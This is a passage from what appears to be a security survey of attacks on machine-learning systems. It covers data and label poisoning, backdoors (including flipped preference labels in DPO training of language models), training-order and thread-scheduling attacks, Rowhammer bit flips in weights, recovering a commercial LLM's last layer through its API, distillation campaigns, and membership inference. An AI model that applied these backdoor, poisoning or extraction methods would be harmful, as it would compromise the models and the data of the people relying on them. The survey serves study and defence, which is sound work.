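These formulas give amounts of data that are certainly enough, and much less may do. Researchers have also found tasks where some increase is unavoidable. Canonne and colleagues studied a defender who must decide whether measurements in *p* dimensions, each following a bell curve, are centred on zero or on a point at least α away. This task is called Gaussian mean testing. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of records needed against each attacker is

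*adaptive: max(√p/α², pη²/α⁴)*

*oblivious: max(√p/α², pη³/α⁴, min(p^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), pη/α²))*

With 100 dimensions and α and η both close to 0.1, these come to about 10,000 and 1,000. In general, the gap can be as large as *n*^(4/3) records against *n*. The gap remains when the adaptive attacker can only add records, so it comes from seeing the data, not from being able to remove records.

But a defender would struggle to benefit from this gap. The method that needs fewer records against an oblivious attacker is too slow for large problems, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every fast method needs the larger number against either attacker. The gap also disappears when the task is to estimate the centre rather than to test whether it is zero.

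The gap is small for another basic task, deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves that withstanding an adaptive attacker takes about as many records as withstanding an oblivious one who controls a very slightly larger share of the data. For some pairs of distributions, however, even a tiny increase in that share greatly raises the number of records needed. The paper also shows that an attacker who can add a 2η share of records is at least about as hard to withstand as one who can replace an η share. For this task, then, a contributor who can't alter other people's records can make up for it by adding about twice as large a share.

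Deletion can produce a larger gap. Blanc and Valiant consider a defender who wants to estimate how many different, equally likely values a source produces. With *N* values, repeats start to appear after roughly √*N* draws, so the defender can judge the number of values by how soon repeats turn up. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats and make a small set of values look like a large one, while an oblivious attacker who removes half the distribution can't prevent them. Against the adaptive attacker, the defender needs about *N* records instead of √*N*, or a million instead of a thousand if there are a million values.

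The most extreme example has infinitely many possible records. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate well from a finite sample if an oblivious attacker adds data. If the attacker is adaptive, no amount of data is enough to keep the error within a fixed multiple of the attacker's share, because the attacker can read the sample and add records that make it look like it came from a different distribution. This is consistent with the subsampling theorems, since the sample they require for additions grows with the number of possible records. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and real computers store only a finite range of records, but the example rules out a version of the theorem that works for additions regardless of how many records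 are possible.

### What this means for a training set

Subsampling makes an adaptive attacker no more effective than an oblivious one, which helps only if the algorithm can already withstand an oblivious attacker, and many training procedures can't. The backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used did not depend on the rest of the dataset, so hiding the dataset would not have stopped the attack. The theorem also assumes that honest records are independent draws from one distribution, but web pages include text copied from, or written in reply to, other pages.

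The theorem also does not protect a developer who trains on all the available data. Keeping only a random tenth of a dataset would leave about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But it would discard nine-tenths of the clean text, and an attacker who expected this could add ten times as many poisoned documents.

Secrecy probably helps most when data is scarce and the attacker needs to find a weakness peculiar to one sample. Researchers studying 171 patients can't spare any records, so they can't use subsampling in place of secrecy. Deng and colleagues suggest that organisations that train a model jointly could use cryptography so that each sees only its own data. They distinguish this from relying on a secret method, because the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution in full. Only the particular sample stays hidden,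 like a randomly chosen cryptographic key.

### Backdoors made with partial knowledge

Backdoor researchers have tested how well attacks work with a substitute for the victim's data. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who can see training examples from only one class, such as a person who supplies photographs of their own face to a face-recognition system. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on public pictures of other classes, then trains it further on the one class they know. They use the surrogate to design a trigger, which they add to a few correctly labelled pictures.

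| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Success of Narcissus | Best result from other clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 6.00% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 people) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 4.00% |

Several of the other attacks used data from every class, and two of them attempted the easier task of getting one chosen class mislabelled. The extra knowledge may still be useful, because the attacks also differ in trigger design, and a better design may have outweighed the missing data.

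A fairer comparison, in the spirit of the FAIL model, keeps the method the same and changes what the attacker knows. When Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate only on unrelated pictures, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by about 11 percentage points, to 85.88%. The attacker still used pictures of the target class to design the trigger, so in the Intel scheme's terms, they can partially inspect the dataset as well as contribute to it. For a class such as birds, though, an outsider could collect similar pictures without seeing the victim's.

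Later attacks need even less. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of at least 90% after poisoning no more than 0.01% of the training data, which would be five pictures in CIFAR-10. The attack exploits the sparsely populated region between two classes, where a few relabelled examples can move the model's decision boundary. It is designed to work even for attackers who have no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data and must rely on public models and synthetic examples. This is plausible because the boundary region depends more on the general features of the classes than on any particular record.

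Earlier proofs that one poisoned record can be enough for a backdoor assumed that the attacker knew either the exact training data or its exact distribution. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) assumes only that the attacker knows summary facts, such as the number of training records and the learning algorithm, plus some further details for certain models. It proves that one record is then enough to plant a backdoor that always works and has a limited effect on ordinary inputs.

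Other researchers still study attackers who can see the whole dataset. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker has the complete clean training set and uses it to choose which examples to alter and relabel, a choice a contributor can't make. This attacker is "black-box" only with respect to the victim's model, whereas Feng and colleagues use the term for an attacker who also lacks direct knowledge of the data.

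A company that relies on keeping its dataset secret to limit what contributors can do would also lose that protection if a contributor managed to extract the private records. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) examines an attacker who knows the format of those records but not their contents, and who has a surrogate model to help design poisoned data. After the company trains on the private and poisoned records together, the attacker queries the model to try to extract the private ones.

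## Restricted and indirect changes to data, training and weights

Someone who can't add records to a dataset may still be able to alter a few existing ones, or to interfere with the training that turns them into weights. In the Intel scheme, altering a few records is limited change to the dataset, and interfering with training is influence over the weights. A defender can usually distinguish the two by asking whether the attacker alters the asset itself or something it depends on. A labelling contractor who gives false labels makes a limited change to the dataset but only influences the weights, because the company's own software computes them from the data.

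The company can find false labels by having someone else label the same images, but it can't check the weights by a similar comparison because it has never had a version trained on honest labels.

### Changing only the labels

A contractor who labels training images can plant a backdoor in an image classifier without altering the images, even if the company collected them itself. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and giving them false labels, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that false labels alone can be enough. They changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, and the resulting classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4% of the test images that carried the trigger, although no training image had contained it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%.

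This is possible because training on an image affects a model only by changing its weights. The researchers first trained their own model on images with the trigger and recorded how its weights changed. They then searched for false labels that, when assigned to the clean images, would push the weights in nearly the same direction.

Some of the labels this produces are not the obvious ones. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) examined 1,500 labels changed to make a classifier mistake trucks with the trigger for deer. Of these, 203 were on pictures of something other than a truck, and 291 were changed to something other than "deer". When Dey and Islam repeated the attack with a faint pattern across the whole image as the trigger, it succeeded 99.7% of the time. With a small patch as the trigger, it succeeded 32.4% of the time in a single run, whereas the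 original paper reported 99.9%.

The attacker needs more access than a typical contractor has. Choosing the labels requires the training images or a good substitute, and a contractor who labels one batch of 500 could not make 1,000 changes. Jha and colleagues consider a group of crowd workers acting together. They also consider distillation, in which a developer trains one model to copy another's answers, so whoever supplies the model being copied supplies every label. An ordinary backdoor in the supplied model did not carry over to the copy, where the trigger worked 0.2% of the time, but labels designed by a version of their method did plant a backdoor in the copy.

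Developers of language models also use labels. Raters mark the better of two answers to the same question, and a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers it plausible that an attacker would swap existing labels, since this doesn't require getting many new pairs into the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that the attacker is limited to the comparisons the developer already has, and can't easily predict how one swap will affect the finished model.

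The immediate effect of a swap is predictable, at least in the simplified version of DPO that the second paper analyses. Training repeatedly calculates a gradient, scales it and subtracts it from the weights. Let *d* be the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers, β a fixed setting, and σ the probability that the model currently gives to the honest label. The pair's contribution to the gradient is then

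*honest label: −β(1 − σ)d*

*swapped label: βσd*

Subtracting the first from the second leaves β*d*. Because σ cancels, a swap changes the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. An attacker who can read the pairs can calculate this amount for each pair and choose a combination that pushes the weights in the desired direction. The finished model is harder to predict because changing one adjustment alters all the later ones.

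### Changing only the inputs

In a clean-label attack, such as the one with the Rottweiler photograph, the attacker alters only the images. Adding a trigger alone, such as a mark in the corner, to correctly labelled images doesn't work. The classifier can learn to recognise a bird from the bird's own features, so it is unlikely to rely on the mark.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) confirmed that this simple version is ineffective, and overcame this by altering the images to make them hard for a classifier to recognise without the trigger, while people still saw birds. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) demonstrated backdoors of this kind for handwritten digits and traffic signs. It altered only examples of the class the attacker wanted the model to name, so the attacker did not have to decide in advance which other classes to disguise.

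A reviewer who compares each image with its label may catch a label-only attack but not a clean-label one, in which the labels still fit the images. Comparing the images with the originals may reveal a clean-label attack but not a label-only one, which leaves the images unchanged.

### Limits written as constraints

Researchers express limits on an attacker as a set of permitted datasets. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define two such sets in order to calculate the worst an attacker could do. In the first, the attacker may alter at most *n* records, and each altered record has to stay close to the original:

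*‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ν*

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the input and label of record *i*, and the tilde marks the altered version. For an image, ε is the most that any one pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with a value of 100 can end up between 92 and 108. Setting ν to zero forbids label changes and gives a clean-label attack, while setting ε to zero gives a label-only attack.

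In the second set, the attacker removes up to *n* records, *S*, and puts the same number of new ones, *S̃*, in their place:

*D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, where |S| = |S̃| ≤ n*

Sosnin and colleagues call replacing *n* records arbitrary because the new records need not resemble the old ones. In the Intel scheme, it is still a limited change unless *n* covers the whole dataset. Neither set of terms describes the outsider with the web page, who only adds records.

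In the first set, the limit on the size of each change and the limit on the number of records partly trade off against each other. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who inject records into the training data of models that predict a number. Making the records less conspicuous reduced the effect of each one, so the attacker needed more of them. The researchers argue that needing more records may be only a small obstacle when the data comes from sensors, because many sensors are the same make and share the same flaws.

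Sosnin and colleagues also assume that each record keeps its place in the training order. An attacker who only reorders the records would satisfy both sets of constraints, even with *n* equal to zero, but the calculated worst case would not apply.

### Changing the order of unaltered records

Most developers train models with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of records. Each adjustment depends on the current weights, and therefore on which records came before.

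An example model has a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0. Each record is a number, and each adjustment moves *w* halfway towards one record's number. The dataset contains the numbers 2 and 10.

| Order | After the first record | After the second record |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10, then 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Both rows contain the same records, but the final weights differ. The effect is larger with ten copies of each number. *w* ends at about 9.99 if all the 2s come first and about 2.01 if all the 10s come first. Alternating them would leave it at about 4.7 or 7.3, depending on which number came last.

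Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give a general formula for this. For two steps it reduces to

*w₃ ≈ w₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁*

where η is the learning rate, *g₁* and *g₂* are the gradients of the two records calculated at the starting weight, and *h₂* measures how quickly the second record's gradient changes as the weight changes. Only the last term depends on the order. In the example η is 0.5, *h₂* is 1, and the gradients are −2 and −10, so the first two terms give 6. The last term subtracts 0.5 if the 2 comes first and 2.5 if the 10 does. Because the term contains η², a learning rate of 0.1 would shrink the gap between the two orders from 2 to 0.08.

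Shumailov and colleagues consider an attacker who has compromised something between the stored data and the training program, such as the disk, the operating system or the software that picks records at random. The attacker can read the records but can't alter them, and in the harder version of the attack can't see the model. During the first epoch (one complete pass through the data), the attacker leaves the order alone and trains a surrogate model on the same records. After that, the attacker uses the surrogate to estimate how badly the real model handles each record, and sorts the records by that estimate.

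The table gives the best accuracy the victim's model reached on test data. The ranges cover four sorting rules.

| Dataset | Normal order | Same batches in a new order | Records regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AGNews (news articles by topic) | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Reordering whole batches does less damage because each batch is still a random sample of the data. Regrouping puts records of similar difficulty together, so hardly any batch represents the dataset. For the two image datasets, even the figures in the last column overstate how well the models did under attack. The models reached those figures in the first epoch, before the attack began, and afterwards did little better than guessing.

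A company would notice a classifier that did no better than chance, so many attackers would find a backdoor more useful. The researchers planted one using a method related to that of Jha and colleagues. They looked for ordinary records whose combined gradient resembled that of images with the trigger, and fed those records to the model. With a trigger that altered about 30% of the image, the backdoor worked 91% of the time for an attacker who could see the model and 56% for one who could not. With a less effective trigger, the rates were 34% and 18%, compared with 11% for a model trained normally.

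Besides changing the order of records, the attacker repeats some and leaves others out, although the paper describes this as reordering. This gives the attacker more power than rearranging a fixed set would, and a log of how often training used each record might expose the repetitions and omissions.

Under either version, a company that compared its stored dataset with a trusted copy would find no difference. Whether the dataset has changed depends on whether its order counts as part of it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues offer a way around this question by listing the batches fed to a model in training as inputs, an asset separate from the dataset. Under this classification, the attacker makes limited changes to the inputs and influences the weights without altering the dataset.

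### Changing the schedule of parallel training

To save time, some developers run many training threads at once. Each thread reads the shared weights, calculates an adjustment from its own batch, and applies it without waiting for the others. By then, other threads may have changed the weights, so the adjustment is slightly out of date. This normally does little harm because the delays are short.

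In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) studied what an attacker could do by controlling only when threads run. The victim rents a server and trains a model inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the server's operating system can't read or alter. An attacker who controls the operating system therefore can't read or alter the training data, code or weights, but can still delay individual threads.

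In the one-weight example, suppose a thread reads *w* while it is 0 and calculates the adjustment for the record 10, which is +5. The attacker pauses the thread before it applies the adjustment, and other threads bring *w* to 6. When the attacker lets the first thread continue, it adds its 5 and *w* becomes 11, which is larger than any number in the data. No ordering of the records could have done that, because an adjustment calculated from the current *w* only moves it halfway to a record.

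The real attack also exploits the falling learning rate. In the researchers' example, the rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at intervals. If a thread stops while the rate is 0.1 and resumes when the others are using 0.001, it applies its gradient at a hundred times their rate.

The researchers tested their attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with published training code. They could return a fully trained model to the accuracy it had before training, or to a level in between. In another version, they made the model give one chosen label up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 10% normally. That version requires the attacker to know the labels in each batch, or at least be able to tell them apart. The attacker must also be able to end training before further adjustments repair the damage.

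This last requirement may explain why the results are compatible with a reassuring theorem from two years earlier. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018) considers a scheduler designed to delay the algorithm using complete information about it. Under what the paper calls reasonable settings, this scheduler can slow training by a factor of at most about √(τ*n*), where *n* is the number of threads and τ measures how far their operations can overlap. With 16 threads and a τ of 100, the limit is about 40. Training still succeeds eventually, but this doesn't help a victim whose training the attacker can stop early.

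### Contributing updates and whole models

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A server sends each participant the current weights, and the participant trains on its own records and returns an update. A malicious participant can submit any update it likes. It can usually read the shared weights, but not the other participants' data or their individual updates.

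Suppose ten hospitals take part, one of the shared weights is 0.30, and the server adds the average of the ten updates to it. Nine hospitals each propose an increase of 0.01. The tenth wants the weight to be 0.50 and submits an update of *u*:

*new weight = 0.30 + (9 × 0.01 + u) / 10*

If the tenth hospital knew the other updates, it would submit 1.91. Without that knowledge, it might assume that they sum to zero and submit 2.00, which gives 0.509. Not seeing the other updates therefore makes very little difference. Averaging is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker must submit an update 200 times as large as an honest one, which the server could easily notice.

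The tenth hospital can also work out the combined update from the other nine. The weight rose by 0.209, so the ten updates added up to 2.09, and the other nine contributed 0.09 of that. If only two hospitals took part, each could calculate the other's update exactly. According to the Intel grid, a contributor can indirectly inspect only its own data, which is too optimistic for a system that shows every participant the total.

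Some servers apply each update as it arrives instead of waiting for a full set. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that fast participants can then dominate the total, and proposes giving their updates less weight. If the tenth hospital sent five updates for every one that each of the others sent, it would supply 5 of every 14 updates, or 36%, despite being only 10% of the group. Its speed would give it some of the advantage that the operating system had over the paused threads.

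Model merging gives a contributor less to see. A developer takes several models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base model, and combines their weights without further training. One simple method is

*merged = base + λ₁(model₁ − base) + λ₂(model₂ − base) + …*

where each λ sets how much of a model's change to keep. Someone who publishes a model in the hope that others will merge it is in much the same position as the outsider with the web page. This person probably knows the base model, but may not know the other models, the values of λ or whether anyone will use the contribution at all.

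If λ is 0.25, a change of 0.8 to one weight becomes a change of 0.2 in the merged model, and another model may cancel it by changing the same weight in the opposite direction. A participant in federated learning could see this in the next round's weights and submit a correction, while an attacker whose published model is merged gets one attempt and may never see the result. But the formula gives only the change in the weights, and a backdoor that depends on many weights could survive being scaled down or fail entirely.

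### Flipping bits in stored weights

Attackers can also alter weights through the hardware that stores them. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. This attack, called Rowhammer, requires only permission to run a program on the same machine.

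Changing one bit can greatly alter a weight because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most important bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced such flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The attacker was an ordinary user sharing the GPU with the victim. A single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

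The researchers found only eight vulnerable bits in the part of the memory they tested, and they had switched off error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of GPU, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Error correction on these GPUs can repair one wrong bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed. Among hundreds of blocks with more than one flip, two had three flips. Even with error correction switched on, the GPUThor team used multiple flips to gain full control of a machine. An intruder with that control could rewrite any weight directly, so a very limited change can lead to arbitrary ones.

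Planting a backdoor takes more precision than ruining a model. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, did it with one flipped bit. They first found a weight that one flip would change enough to be useful without disabling the model, then designed a trigger that acted strongly on that weight. The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. The attacker needed read access to the weights, a few ordinary images and a program on the victim's machine. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit backdoor for quantized models, which store most weights as small whole numbers to save space.

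*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended backdoors of this kind to computers whose main processor and GPU share memory. The attacker ran a program on the main processor and, without access to the GPU's controls, corrupted the weights before the GPU used them. The attacker knew the model in advance because it was public. The backdoor worked 88.9% of the time on average across six configurations.

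Attackers who only want to disable a model don't need to know its weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the small share of numbers that quantized models keep in a more precise format. In one image classifier, flipping a random bit in these numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the rest typically didn't change it.

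The attacker knows the model's architecture, and so where the precise numbers are, but not their values. On a real server, the attack brought the median accuracy of ten models, including four language models, to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. An attacker who has calculated which bits to flip has to start again if the owner fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning doesn't affect this blind attack, because it changes the vulnerable numbers' values but not their locations.

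Like the thief with the upload-only credential, this attacker can alter an asset without reading it, contrary to the Intel grid's assumption. The one-bit backdoors suggest why that assumption is still natural, since those attackers had to know the weights to choose a useful bit.

### Whether a flipped bit is a change or an influence

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list hardware faults as a way to gain influence. This is defensible because a Rowhammer attacker changes the victim's weights without writing to them. The attacker's program reads its own memory, causing an electrical disturbance that flips bits in the weights.

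The result, though, is an altered weight, and they define limited change as altering part of an asset. When an attacker poisons training data, the company's software still writes the weights correctly for the data it received, whereas no software wrote the weight that contains a flipped bit. The owner can find the flipped bit by comparing the weights in memory with the file they were loaded from, and can remove it by reloading the file.

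An attacker can influence a model without changing it. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in memory in the code that runs a model, instead of in the model's weights. The outputs deteriorated while every weight remained correct, so comparing the weights with the original file would have shown no difference. The researchers report that their attack evaded all known defences, mainly because those defences protect the model and not the code that runs it.

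Testing whether the attacker touches the asset itself can therefore lead a defender to classify the same attack in two ways. A flipped weight is an influence when classified by what the attacker acted on, but a limited change when classified by what changed as a result. The classification also depends on which copy of the weights the defender means, since the flip alters the copy in memory but not the file on disk.

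How a defender records Rowhammer affects which attacks appear possible when vulnerabilities are compared with attacks. If the defender records it only as influence over the weights, *C(weights)* contains just influence and indirect inspection, the only other capability that influence implies. Planting a backdoor by editing one weight requires limited change, which is not in the set, so the defender would wrongly conclude that the one-bit backdoor was impossible. Recording limited change to the copy in memory avoids this mistake.

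## Learning about weights and data without opening them

A customer who sends requests to a model, or an observer who watches its encrypted traffic, learns far less than an intruder who copies the whole weights file. But neither has to break into the server that stores the file, and encrypting the file doesn't stop them.

### One layer of a commercial model

OpenAI and Google published almost nothing about the internal design of GPT-4 and PaLM-2, the language models they were selling in 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an ordinary customer of such companies could recover one layer of a model's weights almost exactly, using only API requests.

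The attack exploits the last step of the model's calculation. The earlier layers turn a prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, *g(p)*. The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, which turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

*scores = W · g(p)*

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In Meta's smallest LLaMA model, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 scores cannot vary independently.

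Suppose that *h* is 2 and there are only three tokens, whose scores are the first number, the second number and their sum. A customer who saw the scores for a few prompts would notice that the third always equals the sum of the other two, and conclude that the model computes all three from only two numbers. With a real model, the customer needs slightly more than *h* prompts, after which each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The customer can then count the independent lists to find *h* and use them to recover *W*, except for how the model mixes the *h* numbers internally. For the LLaMA model, that leaves about 17 million unknowns (*h*²) in a layer of 131 million weights.

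Commercial APIs did not show customers all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to control the model's output. By combining these features over many requests, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered *h* for five of its models, and the company confirmed each figure. Ada had an *h* of 1,024 and babbage 2,048, and recovering the whole layer cost $4 and $12 respectively. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers agreed to keep *h* secret and only estimated that recovering the layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. The method can also correct a published description. GPT-2 Small officially has an *h* of 768, but the attack gave about 757, and further checks showed that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

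The recovered layer would be about 2% of the smallest LLaMA model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the calculations in them aren't simple multiplications. They expected no immediate practical harm from an attacker recovering this one layer. Someone who stole the model file would also have the other 98% and could run the model.

The customer never reads any part of the file, but the result is close to partial inspection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that an attacker may reconstruct parts of an asset from what indirect inspection reveals. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used a different kind of access, in which someone running a program on the same server as a language model learned the sizes of all its hidden layers but none of the weights.

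The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers' suggestions included refusing any request that used both features at once, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive, and letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores, which would prevent it. Hiding the probabilities alone would not stop the attack, because a customer can work out the scores by adjusting them until a different token comes first.

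### Copying what a model does

Someone who wants a working substitute for a model doesn't need its weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every input, from accuracy, where the copy only has to perform as well at some task. Researchers have made nearly exact copies of small networks of a simple type, but those methods don't work on commercial language models. Accuracy is easier to achieve than fidelity, and an attacker can get it through distillation, which trains the copy on the original's answers to many prompts. The copy can have a different architecture and different weights.

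In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gave a figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba.

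Some of the copying no longer involves fake accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists companies that silently passed their customers' requests to Claude, and others that bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the purchases harder to stop than direct requests. A provider can close suspicious accounts, but it may not find any if honest customers sold the conversations.

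Three US agencies supported the accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, used against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory's details need some care, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was on sale by the middle of that year. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

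Anthropic can count the requests it received, but it can't directly observe what anyone did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses. The counts are therefore better evidence of how much the copiers collected than of how much their models improved as a result.

### Whether a copy breaches confidentiality

*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) classifies copying a model's function as an attack on confidentiality because the owner regards the model as intellectual property. The problem with this classification is that the copier reads only answers that the service is designed to send. If the copy has different weights, the copier may not know any of the original ones.

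The 1975 definition, which counts an act as unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, covers some of these cases. A company that opens fake accounts to get round a ban obtains answers that the provider did not want it to have, which is an unauthorised release. The case is weaker for purchased transcripts, because the provider willingly sent those answers to the original customers. It is weaker still for gpt-oss-20b, one of the models on the agencies' list, because OpenAI has published its weights for anyone to download.

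*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry researcher Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. So the two sides disagree about permission and motive, and neither claims that anyone read the weights.

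Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is more clearly a breach of confidentiality in the ordinary sense. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some providers hide these steps or show only a summary. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the copiers try to extract this reasoning. If they succeed, they have read something the provider meant to withhold, although the asset is the model's output and not its weights.

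It seems best to record distillation as use of the model together with inspection of its outputs. The owner loses exclusive control of the model's behaviour, which is close to Parker's idea of possession. A company that recorded distillation as a breach of the weights' confidentiality might respond by encrypting them, which would not stop anyone from training a copy on the model's outputs. Someone who steals the weights file can run the original model immediately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, whereas someone who distils the model has to pay to train another one and gets a reliable imitation only of the abilities the prompts covered.

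### Whether a record was in the training data

Customers can also learn about the data behind a model. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Attribute inference fills in a missing detail of a record the attacker partly knows, and data extraction recovers text the attacker does not have. Mo and colleagues rank membership inference as the mildest privacy attack on data. It reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that can be serious if, for example, the dataset comes from a trial of a drug for a particular disease.

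An attacker can test whether a record was in a model's training data because models usually predict their training records slightly better than similar records they have not seen. The size of this difference varies from record to record, so the attacker has to estimate it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains, half with the record and half without. The attacker then checks which half the target resembles more.

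For one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, models whose training data included it gave the right label 99.99% to 100% confidence, and the other models gave it 99.98% to 100%. No test based on that confidence could reliably tell the two groups of models apart. Across 250 randomly chosen pictures, the attack identified 7% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. To identify half of the training pictures, it had to wrongly flag 24% of the others.

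A false-positive rate of 24% makes a test nearly useless for identifying individuals. Suppose an attacker has a list of a million people, 1,000 of whom are in a medical dataset. The test would correctly flag 500 of them, along with about 240,000 people who are not in the dataset.

However, averages hide large differences between records. Tramèr and colleagues took the 5% of pictures that were easiest to identify and the 5% that were hardest, and retested both groups on new models. At the 0.1% error rate, the attack found 73% of the easy ones and 0.1% of the hard ones, the latter being no better than guessing. The easy ones tend to be oddities, such as a bird mislabelled as a cat. A model can predict a typical record from similar ones, but it has to learn an oddity individually.

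Researchers disagree about how well these tests work on large language models, largely because good tests are expensive. To test a commercial model properly, an attacker would need similar shadow models, and Tramèr and colleagues note that training even one could be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper tests apply the same threshold to every record, and in their experiments with pictures did no better than chance at low error rates. A poor result on a large model may therefore mean that the model reveals little, or only that the tester couldn't afford a better test.

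Good results can mislead too. If a researcher takes the known training texts from before a model's cut-off date and the comparison texts from after it, a test can score well just by using references to recent events to separate them. Membership is also hard to define for text that people copy. If a developer excluded a news report from the dataset but trained on forty pages that quote it, a test that classifies the report as training data is wrong, even though the model was trained on most of the report's sentences.

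### Text that a model has memorized

Extraction doesn't depend on that definition, because the attacker ends up with the text. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* surveys related work in which researchers recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, and later training text from ChatGPT at low cost. It also cites evidence that models reproduce a passage more readily if the dataset contains duplicates of it.

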